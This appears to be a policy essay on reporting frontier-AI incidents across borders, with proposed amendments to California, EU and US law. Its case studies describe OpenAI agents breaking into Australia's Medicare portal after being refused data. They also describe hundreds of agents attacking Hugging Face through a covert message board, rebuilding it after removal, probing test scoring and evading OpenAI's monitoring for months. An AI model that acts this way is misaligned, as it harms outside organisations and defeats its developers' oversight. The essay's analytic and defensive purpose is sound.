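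On 1 December, Britain's AISI reported a test on a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It told the models only to gain administrative control of the network's research section. GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run for GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Specialists in any country could understand that result and try to repeat it without having read OpenAI's framework.

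The institute also published the test's weaknesses. The safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was disabled, and a fault in the set-up gave the models an easier start than intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

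Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice alongside the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the centre urged organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, fix flaws within hours and practise their response to an attack. The centre also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. The two British documents come closer to a completed warning form than anything OpenAI had to publish, and any government could read them. They appeared 89 days after customers first got access to GPT-6 Astra.

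## Intrusions across borders before any warning: OpenAI's agents in mid-2026

OpenAI announced Astra's possible capabilities before anyone reported harm from it. Earlier that summer, other OpenAI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers, including a foreign government's. Australia learned of this 84 days later, when OpenAI emailed a public inbox.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on almost 100 pages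 of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reported that the agent also wrote files onto an internal server. In September, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had called the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's contact with three other public bodies' websites, including the Institute's, as "entirely normal". The documents tabled later suggest that this description was too generous, at least for the Institute.

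| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the case | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency reports it to the national cyber security centre | 89 |
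| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 98 |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to tell Australia. The news took nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the second delay. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, a report would have been due by about 15 August. The first delay was longer, and OpenAI found the intrusion only by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

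In the email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" in the portal. A model had used it to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file. OpenAI had found no sign that the model had taken credentials, deleted data or kept its access, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. This was enough for the agency's engineers, who confirmed the flaw five days later. But the quoted passages don't cover which model was involved, whether it was still running, or how often similar runs had ended the same way, which a government would also have wanted to know when deciding how worried to be.

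OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Nobody read it for almost 36 hours. A contact point that is always available, as the nuclear convention requires, would have helped here.

Albanese said he had raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately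 in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

No American agency appears to have warned the Australian government, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had told any American agency about the portal. The US government may have had nothing to pass on, since none of the AI laws then in force required OpenAI to report the intrusion to it. The lack of a channel can't explain the missing warning, because the two countries already share intelligence closely.

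### The July attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the attack itself. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability internally, with the usual cyber safeguards turned off.

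In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that the attack took place on 11–13 July and that it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had made the attack public. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, likewise reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had heard about it.

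Hugging Face initially counted more than 17,000 automated actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a covert message board, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026). METR's own report, also published on 26 August, put the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. OpenAI found that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

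Other parts of the story changed too. The first accounts, such as Fortune's, said the models were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded a month later that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, two OpenAI employees told a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August that the company had known about the message board before the attack. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the agents' activity for about two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it. The company removed the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Another government that received a warning on 21 July would therefore have needed at least two updates to understand what had happened.

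An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It is not publicly known which authorities these were, what OpenAI told them, or whether they informed any other country. Hugging Face is American, but developers worldwide use its platform, so other governments had good reason to want the details.

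Several American states had to ask for details. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack on Hugging Face one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of the other incidents, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). If so, California still lacked basic facts four months after the attack, despite having had an AI incident law since January.

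### Whether California's law required a report

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, and nobody had reported a death, an injury or anything close to a billion dollars of damage. The attack could therefore have qualified only under the fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer.

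Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide it into three conditions and are unsure whether the attack met all of them. They wrote in July, and some information that has emerged since then is relevant to their argument.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which could be seen as deception or simply as using every means they had to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding of a covert message board supports the view that they used deception. But by Küsters' account of the Las Vegas talk, concealment wasn't the main problem. Some agents' written reasoning apparently showed that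 they recognised their actions as illegitimate, and OpenAI failed to spot this among millions of records.

The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because the evaluation was meant to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading is better, since the exclusion covers only tests for deception.

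The last condition is that the behaviour demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage, injured nobody, and fell far short of the mass harm the statute describes. The counterargument is that the condition concerns risk, so it could be met without serious harm. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without human direction, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Even so, a company could argue in good faith that breaking into a website for AI developers doesn't show that its models could cause a billion dollars of damage.

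OpenAI might have had a stronger reason to report when it first found the message board. The agents were using it to share ways around the company's tests, and the fourth category doesn't require an outside victim. But the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk would apply.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, but reports are supposed to give officials the information to investigate. A developer that isn't sure can decide not to report, and the state may never find out about the incident.

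The Medicare case is easier to classify. The law covers deception "against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's own controls, but the agent got round Services Australia's restrictions on the portal. As far as is known, OpenAI had allowed the agent to use the internet, and the agent had not hidden anything from the company. Even wiping the portal's data would not have fallen under this category unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in the process.

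Bonta's suit doesn't settle whether the law required an incident report. It relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and press accounts don't mention a missing report, which fits the view that none was due. But the Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could in principle use it to allege a breach of another statute. Governor Newsom seems to share the narrow reading, since in September he asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

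### Whether EU law required one

The questions under the EU's AI Act are whether it covers incidents during a company's internal tests and whether either intrusion did the kind of harm that makes an incident serious.

Küsters, of the think tank cep, thinks the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. He also reads the duty to report serious incidents as applying only to providers of models already on the market. Because the test was internal and the main model was unreleased, he sees no clear channel for reporting the attack to the AI Office.

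There are also arguments that the Act did apply. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI's description of the second model as "pre-release" suggests that Sol was already available. If Sol was on the European market, OpenAI had reporting duties for at least that model. The Act also requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, and it would be odd if that duty disappeared whenever a company was testing. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI hadn't planned to test anything on Hugging Face's systems, but it apparently let the Medicare agent work on the live internet. Küsters himself wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-release testing.

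Even if the Act covers both events, neither clearly meets its definition of a serious incident. Nobody reported a death, serious harm to health or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack could have counted as a breach of fundamental rights law if the agents had taken Europeans' personal data, but in late July it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer data. The Medicare agent apparently saw no personal records.

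The code of practice is more demanding. The Hugging Face attack seems to qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. If the five days ran from 20 July, the report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI could rely on the Act's narrower definition, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules in any case.

For the Medicare portal, five days from 12 August would have been 17 August, more than three weeks before the email to Services Australia. But it is hard to call an incident *serious* if it was "relatively minor". The report would also have gone to the European Commission, which would then have had to decide whether it could and should tell the Australian government.

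### What an incident report would have left out

If OpenAI had filed a California incident report on the Hugging Face intrusion by 4 August, 15 days after the intrusion was discovered, the four items on California's form would have added little to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. The table shows the information another government would have needed under each of the four core items on the warning form.

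| Core item | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Capability crossed | Agents can attack a real company together without human direction, and rebuild a shared message board that the developer has removed | An agent given an ordinary research task may break into a website that refuses it data |
| Confidence | How hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether they could do it again | How many similar runs OpenAI checked, and how many ended in an intrusion |
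| Affected domains | Cyber and loss of control, and any other organisations the agents reached | Loss of control more than advanced hacking, and any other government sites involved |
| Mitigation status | Which models OpenAI had stopped, why its monitoring had failed, and when testing would resume | Whether the model still had internet access, and whether the portal was still vulnerable |

The California form has no separate field for any of these. A company could include them in its statement describing the incident, but the law requires that statement to be "short and plain", which doesn't encourage extra detail. Arnold and Llerena list many of the same unanswered questions about Hugging Face, including how long the breach went undetected, whether the company had seen similar incidents before, and whether any harm was continuing.

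An EU report under the code would have covered mitigation much better. Later versions of the report on the Hugging Face incident would probably have revealed the earlier discovery of the message board and the failure of OpenAI's monitoring. But a report on one incident shows only what a model did once, so officials would still need repeated tests to learn whether it could do the same against a better-defended target, or whether a single agent could do it without hundreds of others.

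The Medicare case needs a different kind of evidence, about how readily the agent broke in rather than how skilled it was. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that the Australian breaches were "not super sophisticated", which may well be true. But an agent with modest hacking ability can still cause an international incident if it tries to get around a refusal. A report that rated its hacking skills as low could give another government false reassurance.

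A count of past incidents wouldn't show this either. If all 80 incidents Bonta cited had come from the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed, the rate would be below one in ten million. But in most of those runs, the agent probably never encountered a website that refused it something it was trying to get. A foreign government would need the rate among runs where that happened, and neither California's incident form nor the EU code's incident report specifically calls for it.

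## What the laws have in common, and the amendments that would close the gap

The table compares the laws and bills as they apply to a large developer whose model has harmed nobody. It rates the four core items on what officials would normally have by the time the developer releases the model.

| Regime | Trigger | Capability crossed | Confidence | Affected domains | Mitigation status | Clock | Power to share abroad |
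|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Release, risk from internal use, incidents (mostly harmful) | Partly | Mostly missing | Partly | Partly | By release; every 3 months; incidents 15 days | None stated |
| New York (January 2027) | As in California | Partly | Mostly missing | Partly | Partly | As in California, but incidents 72 hours | "Other governmental entities", undefined |
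| Illinois (January 2027) | As in California | Partly | Mostly missing | Partly | Partly | As in New York | None stated |
| US federal law today | None | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | None | No compulsory reports to share |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capability or behaviour, theft of weights, near miss | Covered | Missing | Effects on the US only | Partly | 7 days or less | None stated |
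| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Release, risk from internal use, incidents, an evaluator's changed finding | Partly | Partly, through evaluators | Partly | Partly | By release; every 3 months; incidents 72 hours; evaluators 7 days or less | None stated |
| EU AI Act and code | Training compute, sale in the EU, incidents | Mostly covered | Mostly covered | Partly | Mostly covered | Model report by launch or 15 business days later; incidents 2 to 15 days | Foreign regulators, under a confidentiality arrangement |
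| China | Public service, serious cyber incidents | Missing | Missing | Content risks only | Partly | Incidents 1 to 4 hours | None stated |

Under the laws in force, a developer has to report when a model passes a compute threshold, reaches customers or causes harm. The American state laws also require reports at regular intervals. None of them requires a report simply because an unreleased model is found to have a dangerous capability. Representative Moran's bill would require one, and the revoked order of 2023 came close to doing so. The EU collects the most detail and is the only jurisdiction with an express power to share confidential information abroad, but its detailed report is not due until launch.

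### Two earlier plans

In June 2024, while the Biden order was still in force, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reporting system for dangerous capabilities, loosely modelled on the way security researchers report software flaws. Developers, outside testers and whistleblowers would send their findings to a single government office, the coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them, before the public heard.

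One of their examples is an AI tool for designing proteins. Academic biologists test it before release and find that it can design dangerous viruses that DNA-synthesis companies' screening would miss. They tell the developer, which must report the finding to the coordinator. A military laboratory checks the result, and the DNA companies start work on better screening. In the scenario, many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, so most of the time defenders have to prepare comes from the early report.

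O'Brien and colleagues doubted that the 2023 order could support such a system. The government had used the legal power behind it only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wasn't set up to share reports widely with other agencies. They wanted Congress to create the reporting duty instead. Their plan covered only the United States and left open how the country should share findings with others.

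OpenAI's federal blueprint of 2 June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes further than the state laws in some respects. It proposes that CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would also share measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

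But the blueprint's duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models". CAISI would learn of a finding like the one in the March example through the pre-release evaluation or a periodic outside assessment, and neither has to take place at the time the developer makes the finding.

### Make a crossing reportable without harm

The sample wording below mostly amends California's SB 53, because New York and Illinois copied its structure. The California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" in section 22757.11(d), which has four items. A fifth could read:

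> (5) A finding by a large frontier developer that a frontier model has reached a capability threshold in the developer's frontier AI framework, or that the developer cannot rule this out after assessing the model. A finding counts even if it comes from an evaluation and the model has harmed nobody. A developer that skips an assessment required by its framework shall report as if it could not rule the capability out.

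Without the words "after assessing the model", every new model would be reportable on its first day, because nobody can rule out a capability they haven't tested for. The last sentence prevents a company from avoiding the duty by skipping the assessment. The item covers only large developers because smaller ones don't have to set thresholds.

If the Legislature added a crossing to this definition, the rest of the law would apply to it too. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if a developer failed to report a crossing, and the state could forward any report it received to the federal government. The Legislature would have to make the same change in the Labor Code, where SB 53 has a second copy of the definition that helps determine which employees the law protects. The two copies already differ. A theft of model weights that causes only property damage is a critical safety incident in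 the Labor Code copy but not in this one, so a developer doesn't have to report it.

California's annual review of the law is unlikely to raise the issue. From January 2027, the Department of Technology has to recommend updates to three definitions, all concerning the models and companies the law covers. "Critical safety incident" isn't one of them. New York's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lets the state's new AI office recommend any change in its yearly report, but the first report is due in 2028.

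Moran's bill would need only a few extra words to make a developer report when it "knows, reasonably believes or, after testing, cannot rule out" that a model has a listed capability. In Europe, the code of practice could require signatories to tell the AI Office within days when a model reaches a new risk tier.

### Cover models that stay inside the company

The new item (5) would already cover the March model in California, because the definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release. But the definition covers only a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The March model's training took 1.2 × 10²⁶, so it would have become a frontier model only about 83% of the way through. A company that found the same ability in a version from before that point could argue that it had nothing to report.

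The quarterly summaries have a different problem, since they cover the risk from internal use and may leave out what the model can do. Section 22757.12(d) could instead require:

> a summary of every assessment of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, and of any catastrophic risk from its internal use, whether or not the developer plans to deploy the model. In this chapter, "frontier model" includes a model that the developer expects to pass the computing threshold before training ends.

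The EU would find this harder because its Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. It also has a weak claim to information about a model that an American company uses only in California. A narrower rule could cover companies that already sell in Europe:

> A provider that has placed a model with systemic risk on the Union market shall notify the AI Office when any of its other models, including one used only internally, reaches a higher risk tier.

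Governments could hear about a model's risks even earlier, before it is trained. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to share with their home governments, "as appropriate", safety information too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggested that before training a model, these companies should report how capable they expect it to be and whether they expect it to approach a risk threshold. Officials could compare the forecast with the planned compute, training time and amount of data, and ask questions if the figures were inconsistent. Belfield acknowledges that training sometimes produces surprises, so a forecast would help officials prepare but couldn't replace a report of the test result.

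### Require the four core items

California's incident form has four fields, set out in section 22757.13(a), and New York's and Illinois's are the same. Four more would cover the core of the warning form:

> (5) What the model did or may be able to do, its starting point and tools, any human help, and the hardest related task it failed.
>
> (6) Whether tests showed the capability or could not rule it out, the number of attempts and successes, the time allowed per attempt, and any outside evaluator's result.
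>
> (7) Whether the model reached the threshold, did not reach it or was not tested for each of cyberattack, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, and any software, industries and countries the developer knows to be exposed.
>
> (8) Who has access, how the developer protects the weights, how the safeguards performed when testers attacked them, and the dates of the next review and any planned release.

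Much of this follows a list by O'Brien and colleagues, who asked for a full account of the tests and their results, the scale of the testing, who took part, and current and planned safeguards. They didn't ask which software or countries were exposed, perhaps because they were writing for American agencies.

They also said a report should leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods. These are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing model. The four fields above don't include them.

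### Ask for a short first notice, then updates

Section 22757.13(c), which sets California's 15-day deadline for incidents, could have a separate rule for findings:

> The developer shall file a first notice within 72 hours of making a finding, or of learning facts that would lead a reasonable developer to make one. It shall complete the items it can and mark the rest "not yet known". It shall file an update within 14 days, whenever an item changes materially, and at least every 60 days until the Office closes the case.

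The phrase about a reasonable developer, which resembles New York's rule, is there because companies decide for themselves when a result becomes an official finding. Without it, a company could delay the report by postponing the meeting where it makes that decision.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports can be unreliable if the deadline assumes that the company has already found the root cause or measured the full impact. That is a good reason not to demand a complete report in three days, but the first notice doesn't have to include the root cause or the full impact. Short deadlines also have precedents. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2022 American law that gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour.

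After several companies have crossed the same threshold, full reports on each new model would add little. The regulator could then accept a one-line notice unless the model did much better than earlier ones.

### Describe thresholds as tasks

Section 22757.12(a)(2) requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, but leaves the form to the company. The Legislature could add:

> For each threshold, the developer shall specify at least one task, the starting conditions, the tools and time allowed, and the success rate at which it treats the threshold as reached. The developer shall also report its results on any reference task that the Office designates.

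A reference task is one that all developers give their models under the same conditions. If a model that one company rates "High" took over a standard simulated network in 4 of 20 attempts, and a model that another company rates "Level 3" did so in 12 of 20, an official in either country would know which model was better at attacking that network.

Many experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers wanted a standards body or a non-governmental organisation to develop a common language with companies and agencies. It would also help sort reports by the response needed, such as "track closely" or "take mitigating actions".

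Developers may train their models on reference tasks once they know them, as they do with public benchmarks. The institute that runs the tests would therefore have to keep the actual networks and questions private and replace them regularly.

Illinois could make this change before anyone has to comply with the old version. Its law doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework until January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

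### Allow officials to send an extract abroad

American states should not conduct their own diplomacy with Beijing, so their part is to get reports to Washington. Under section 22757.13(e), California's officials "may" transmit incident reports to the federal government. An amendment could provide that they "shall" transmit findings within 24 hours, and could add the summaries of internal use to the section's list of reports.

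Congress would then have to authorise the message abroad, which would also protect officials from the federal law against disclosing trade secrets. Either of the House bills could include a section like this:

> The Secretary of Commerce, with the agreement of the Secretary of State, may give a foreign government an extract from a report if doing so is likely to help prevent or limit serious harm. The extract may describe the capability, the evidence for it, the systems at risk and the safeguards. It may not include weights, source code, training methods, the location of the weights or instructions for an attack. The recipient shall agree to keep the extract confidential and use it only for protection.

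The last condition has a precedent in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which lets members use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or detecting threats. Those companies have signed a contract, but Washington couldn't do much if Beijing used an extract for something else, so officials should write every extract assuming Beijing might do so. The condition is more useful for controlling which Chinese companies and agencies can officially receive the text.

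OpenAI's blueprint also calls for trusted channels and coordinated responses to serious incidents, but only among democratic nations. A law that followed it literally would help the United States warn the United Kingdom but would not support the channel with China.

### Which changes need a statute

| Amendment | Needs legislation | A regulator could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing reportable without harm | California, Illinois, Congress; the EU, to bind companies outside the code | Perhaps New York, by rule; the EU for signatories, by revising the code |
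| Models used only internally | California and Illinois, to guarantee test results in the summaries; the EU | All three states could ask for test results in their guidance on summaries |
| Four core items | Only to make the new fields clearly enforceable | All three states, by changing the form; the Commerce Department, if the FRONTIER Act passes |
| First notice and updates | California and Illinois, for binding deadlines | All three states could add a "not yet known" box |
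| Thresholds as tasks | All three states, for a firm duty | CAISI or Britain's AISI could publish reference tasks; the AI Office could explain what "measurable" means |
| Extract to other states | Congress, for a clear power | The European Commission, by agreeing confidentiality terms with a foreign regulator |

New York has the most room to act without its legislature, because its new office has rulemaking authority, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's internet regulator issued the incident measures itself and could presumably amend them, but a general duty to test for dangerous capabilities might need a new law.

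Changing the forms is the easiest first step. California's statute lists what the incident form has to include and doesn't forbid other questions, so the state could add the four fields within weeks. Developers might leave them blank, and until the definition of an incident changes, they would use the form only for events that meet the current one. Even so, officials in other states and countries would have a tested form to copy.

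### What a rival could learn

A warning gives a competitor useful information. If the United States tells China that a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, Chinese laboratories learn that this is possible and Chinese spies learn that the weights are worth stealing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. In a close race, knowing that an approach has worked could save a competitor months.

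This is a serious objection to sending some warnings abroad, but it doesn't apply to the first five amendments, which concern reporting to the American government. Under the sixth, officials "may" send an extract, so they could wait if one well-guarded company had the capability and nobody else was likely to have it soon. Meanwhile, they could protect American hospitals and banks.

The balance shifts toward warning as a capability spreads. If Chinese developers will probably have it within six months, the warning gives away at most a six-month lead, and in return Chinese hospitals get time to prepare for attacks by criminals or escaped agents. Companies also announce many of these capabilities publicly, as OpenAI did with Astra and Zhipu with GLM-5.3. A rival would then learn little more from a confidential extract about what is possible, and the extract could focus on which systems to protect.

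### What an attacker could learn

A description detailed enough to help defenders might also help someone reproduce the attack. The receiving government could also be the attacker, since intelligence services sometimes keep unknown software flaws for their own use.

The sender can reduce this danger by first telling the maker of the vulnerable software. The extract would refer only to "two common remote-access products" until a fix was available or someone had started using the flaw, and would then name them. Chinese hospitals would lose some time because they wouldn't know exactly what to check, but they could still restrict remote access and watch for unusual logins.

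For biological weapons, a safe extract might contain little more than the domain, the strength of the evidence and the type of defence that needs attention, such as DNA screening. Such an extract would be much less useful than a cyber warning, and sometimes the right decision will be not to send it.

The reports kept within the country would also be a target, because one office would hold details of the weaknesses of several leading models. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the coordinator to have extremely strong security and to collect only what it needs to sort reports. The same risk is a good argument for the short list of fields.

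### Whether companies would test less

If a bad test result leads to paperwork and a call from the government, a company may prefer not to run the test. It could also run an easy test and report that the model failed.

The sample wording treats a skipped test as a result the company can't rule out, so a company couldn't avoid the report by skipping the test. Easy tests are harder to prevent, but officials could spot many of them from the confidence field. An official who reads "two attempts, 30 minutes each, no hacking tools" would know not to rely on the result. Developers also have other reasons to test, because customers ask for results and the EU's code requires them.

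Companies will be more candid if reporting is safe for them. O'Brien and colleagues expected that under unclear rules, some companies would report too much because they feared penalties for silence, and others too little because they weren't sure the law protected what they sent. They wanted the government to ensure that sharing test results didn't expose a company to regulatory liability. Moran's bill has a version of this protection. The protection should cover the finding but not a company's failure to act on it. Otherwise, a developer could report a danger, release the model anyway and claim immunity.

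Some companies would probably still search less hard for the worst results. Nobody can say how many, because no country has tried a rule like this for long.

### False alarms

A rule that includes "cannot rule out" will produce reports about models that turn out to be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum argues that too many reports can hide the ones that matter.

Suppose, for illustration, that eight companies each test for three kinds of capability every quarter, which makes 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 assessments a year. In 6 of them, the model has crossed a threshold. Companies report all 6, and also 18 of the other 90 because they can't rule the capability out. Officials then receive 24 reports a year, or two a month, and one in four is about a model that has crossed a threshold.

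If Washington forwarded all 24, Beijing might well stop reading them. Suppose American testers first repeat each test, and the repeats confirm 5 of the 6 real crossings but also 2 of the 18 false ones. Washington would then send 7 warnings a year, 5 of them correct.

| | Reports | Real | Share real | Real crossings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything companies report | 24 | 6 | 25% | 0 |
| After a repeat test | 7 | 5 | 71% | 1 |

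The repeat test takes time and misses one real crossing. It helps only if it can catch the company's mistakes, and a government that used the same tasks and tools would probably repeat many of them.

How accurate a warning needs to be depends on what the receiver would do with it. Acting makes sense when

p × B > C,

where p is the chance that the warning is right, B is the damage that acting would prevent and C is the cost of acting. With p at 25%, the damage prevented has to be more than four times the cost. Asking hospitals to check their remote-access software could easily pass this test, while disconnecting them from the internet for a week probably wouldn't. A government could therefore send an unconfirmed finding if it was urgent, clearly marked, and asked only for cheap precautions.

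Twenty-four reports a year is also a manageable number. O'Brien and colleagues expected between 100 and 1,000, and estimated that an office with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million could handle them. The real figures could be very different from this example, which is another reason to collect reports at home for a year or so before deciding what to send abroad routinely.

### Starting with serious harm

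Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. A narrow channel has benefits, since both governments can recognise a hospital shutdown, neither has to reveal an advantage, and officials can practise on a few clear cases. According to VOA, McGuire told a panel that the limited results of September's summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

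But a message about a hospital shutdown would arrive too late for the receiving government to prepare. It would still be valuable, because the government would learn where the agent came from and whether it was still running. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research among the possible incidents. Officials could learn of these before anyone outside the company was hurt.

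The two governments could start with warnings about serious harm and add warnings about capabilities later. Governments have put existing channels to new uses before. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, President Obama used the Cold War hotline to Moscow in October 2016 to warn President Putin about cyber interference in the American election.

Congress and the states don't have to wait for that second stage. Even a channel limited to harm would need the four core items and the power to share them. The domestic rules would also stay in force if relations with China broke down. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and China could leave the AI channel just as easily. American officials would still receive the reports and could use them to protect American systems or warn allies.

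### Relying on voluntary briefings

Companies can already call an official, which is faster than filing a form. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' voluntary sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements in the first year. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra the day after reaching it, within the 72-hour deadline proposed above.

OpenAI also took at least 29 days after finding the intrusion to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. A company's willingness to report can vary from case to case, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report. The California Legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient across the industry. OpenAI seems to agree, since it wrote in its blueprint that the world needs more than voluntary commitments.

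A badly written duty could still damage the informal contacts. The Forum warns that companies will share less if something they say in a voluntary discussion can trigger a legal obligation. Lawmakers could deal with this in one sentence:

> A voluntary briefing to the Office or a federal agency counts as a first notice if the developer confirms it in writing within 72 hours, and no one may use the briefing itself as evidence of a violation.

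A developer could then call first and fill in the form afterwards.
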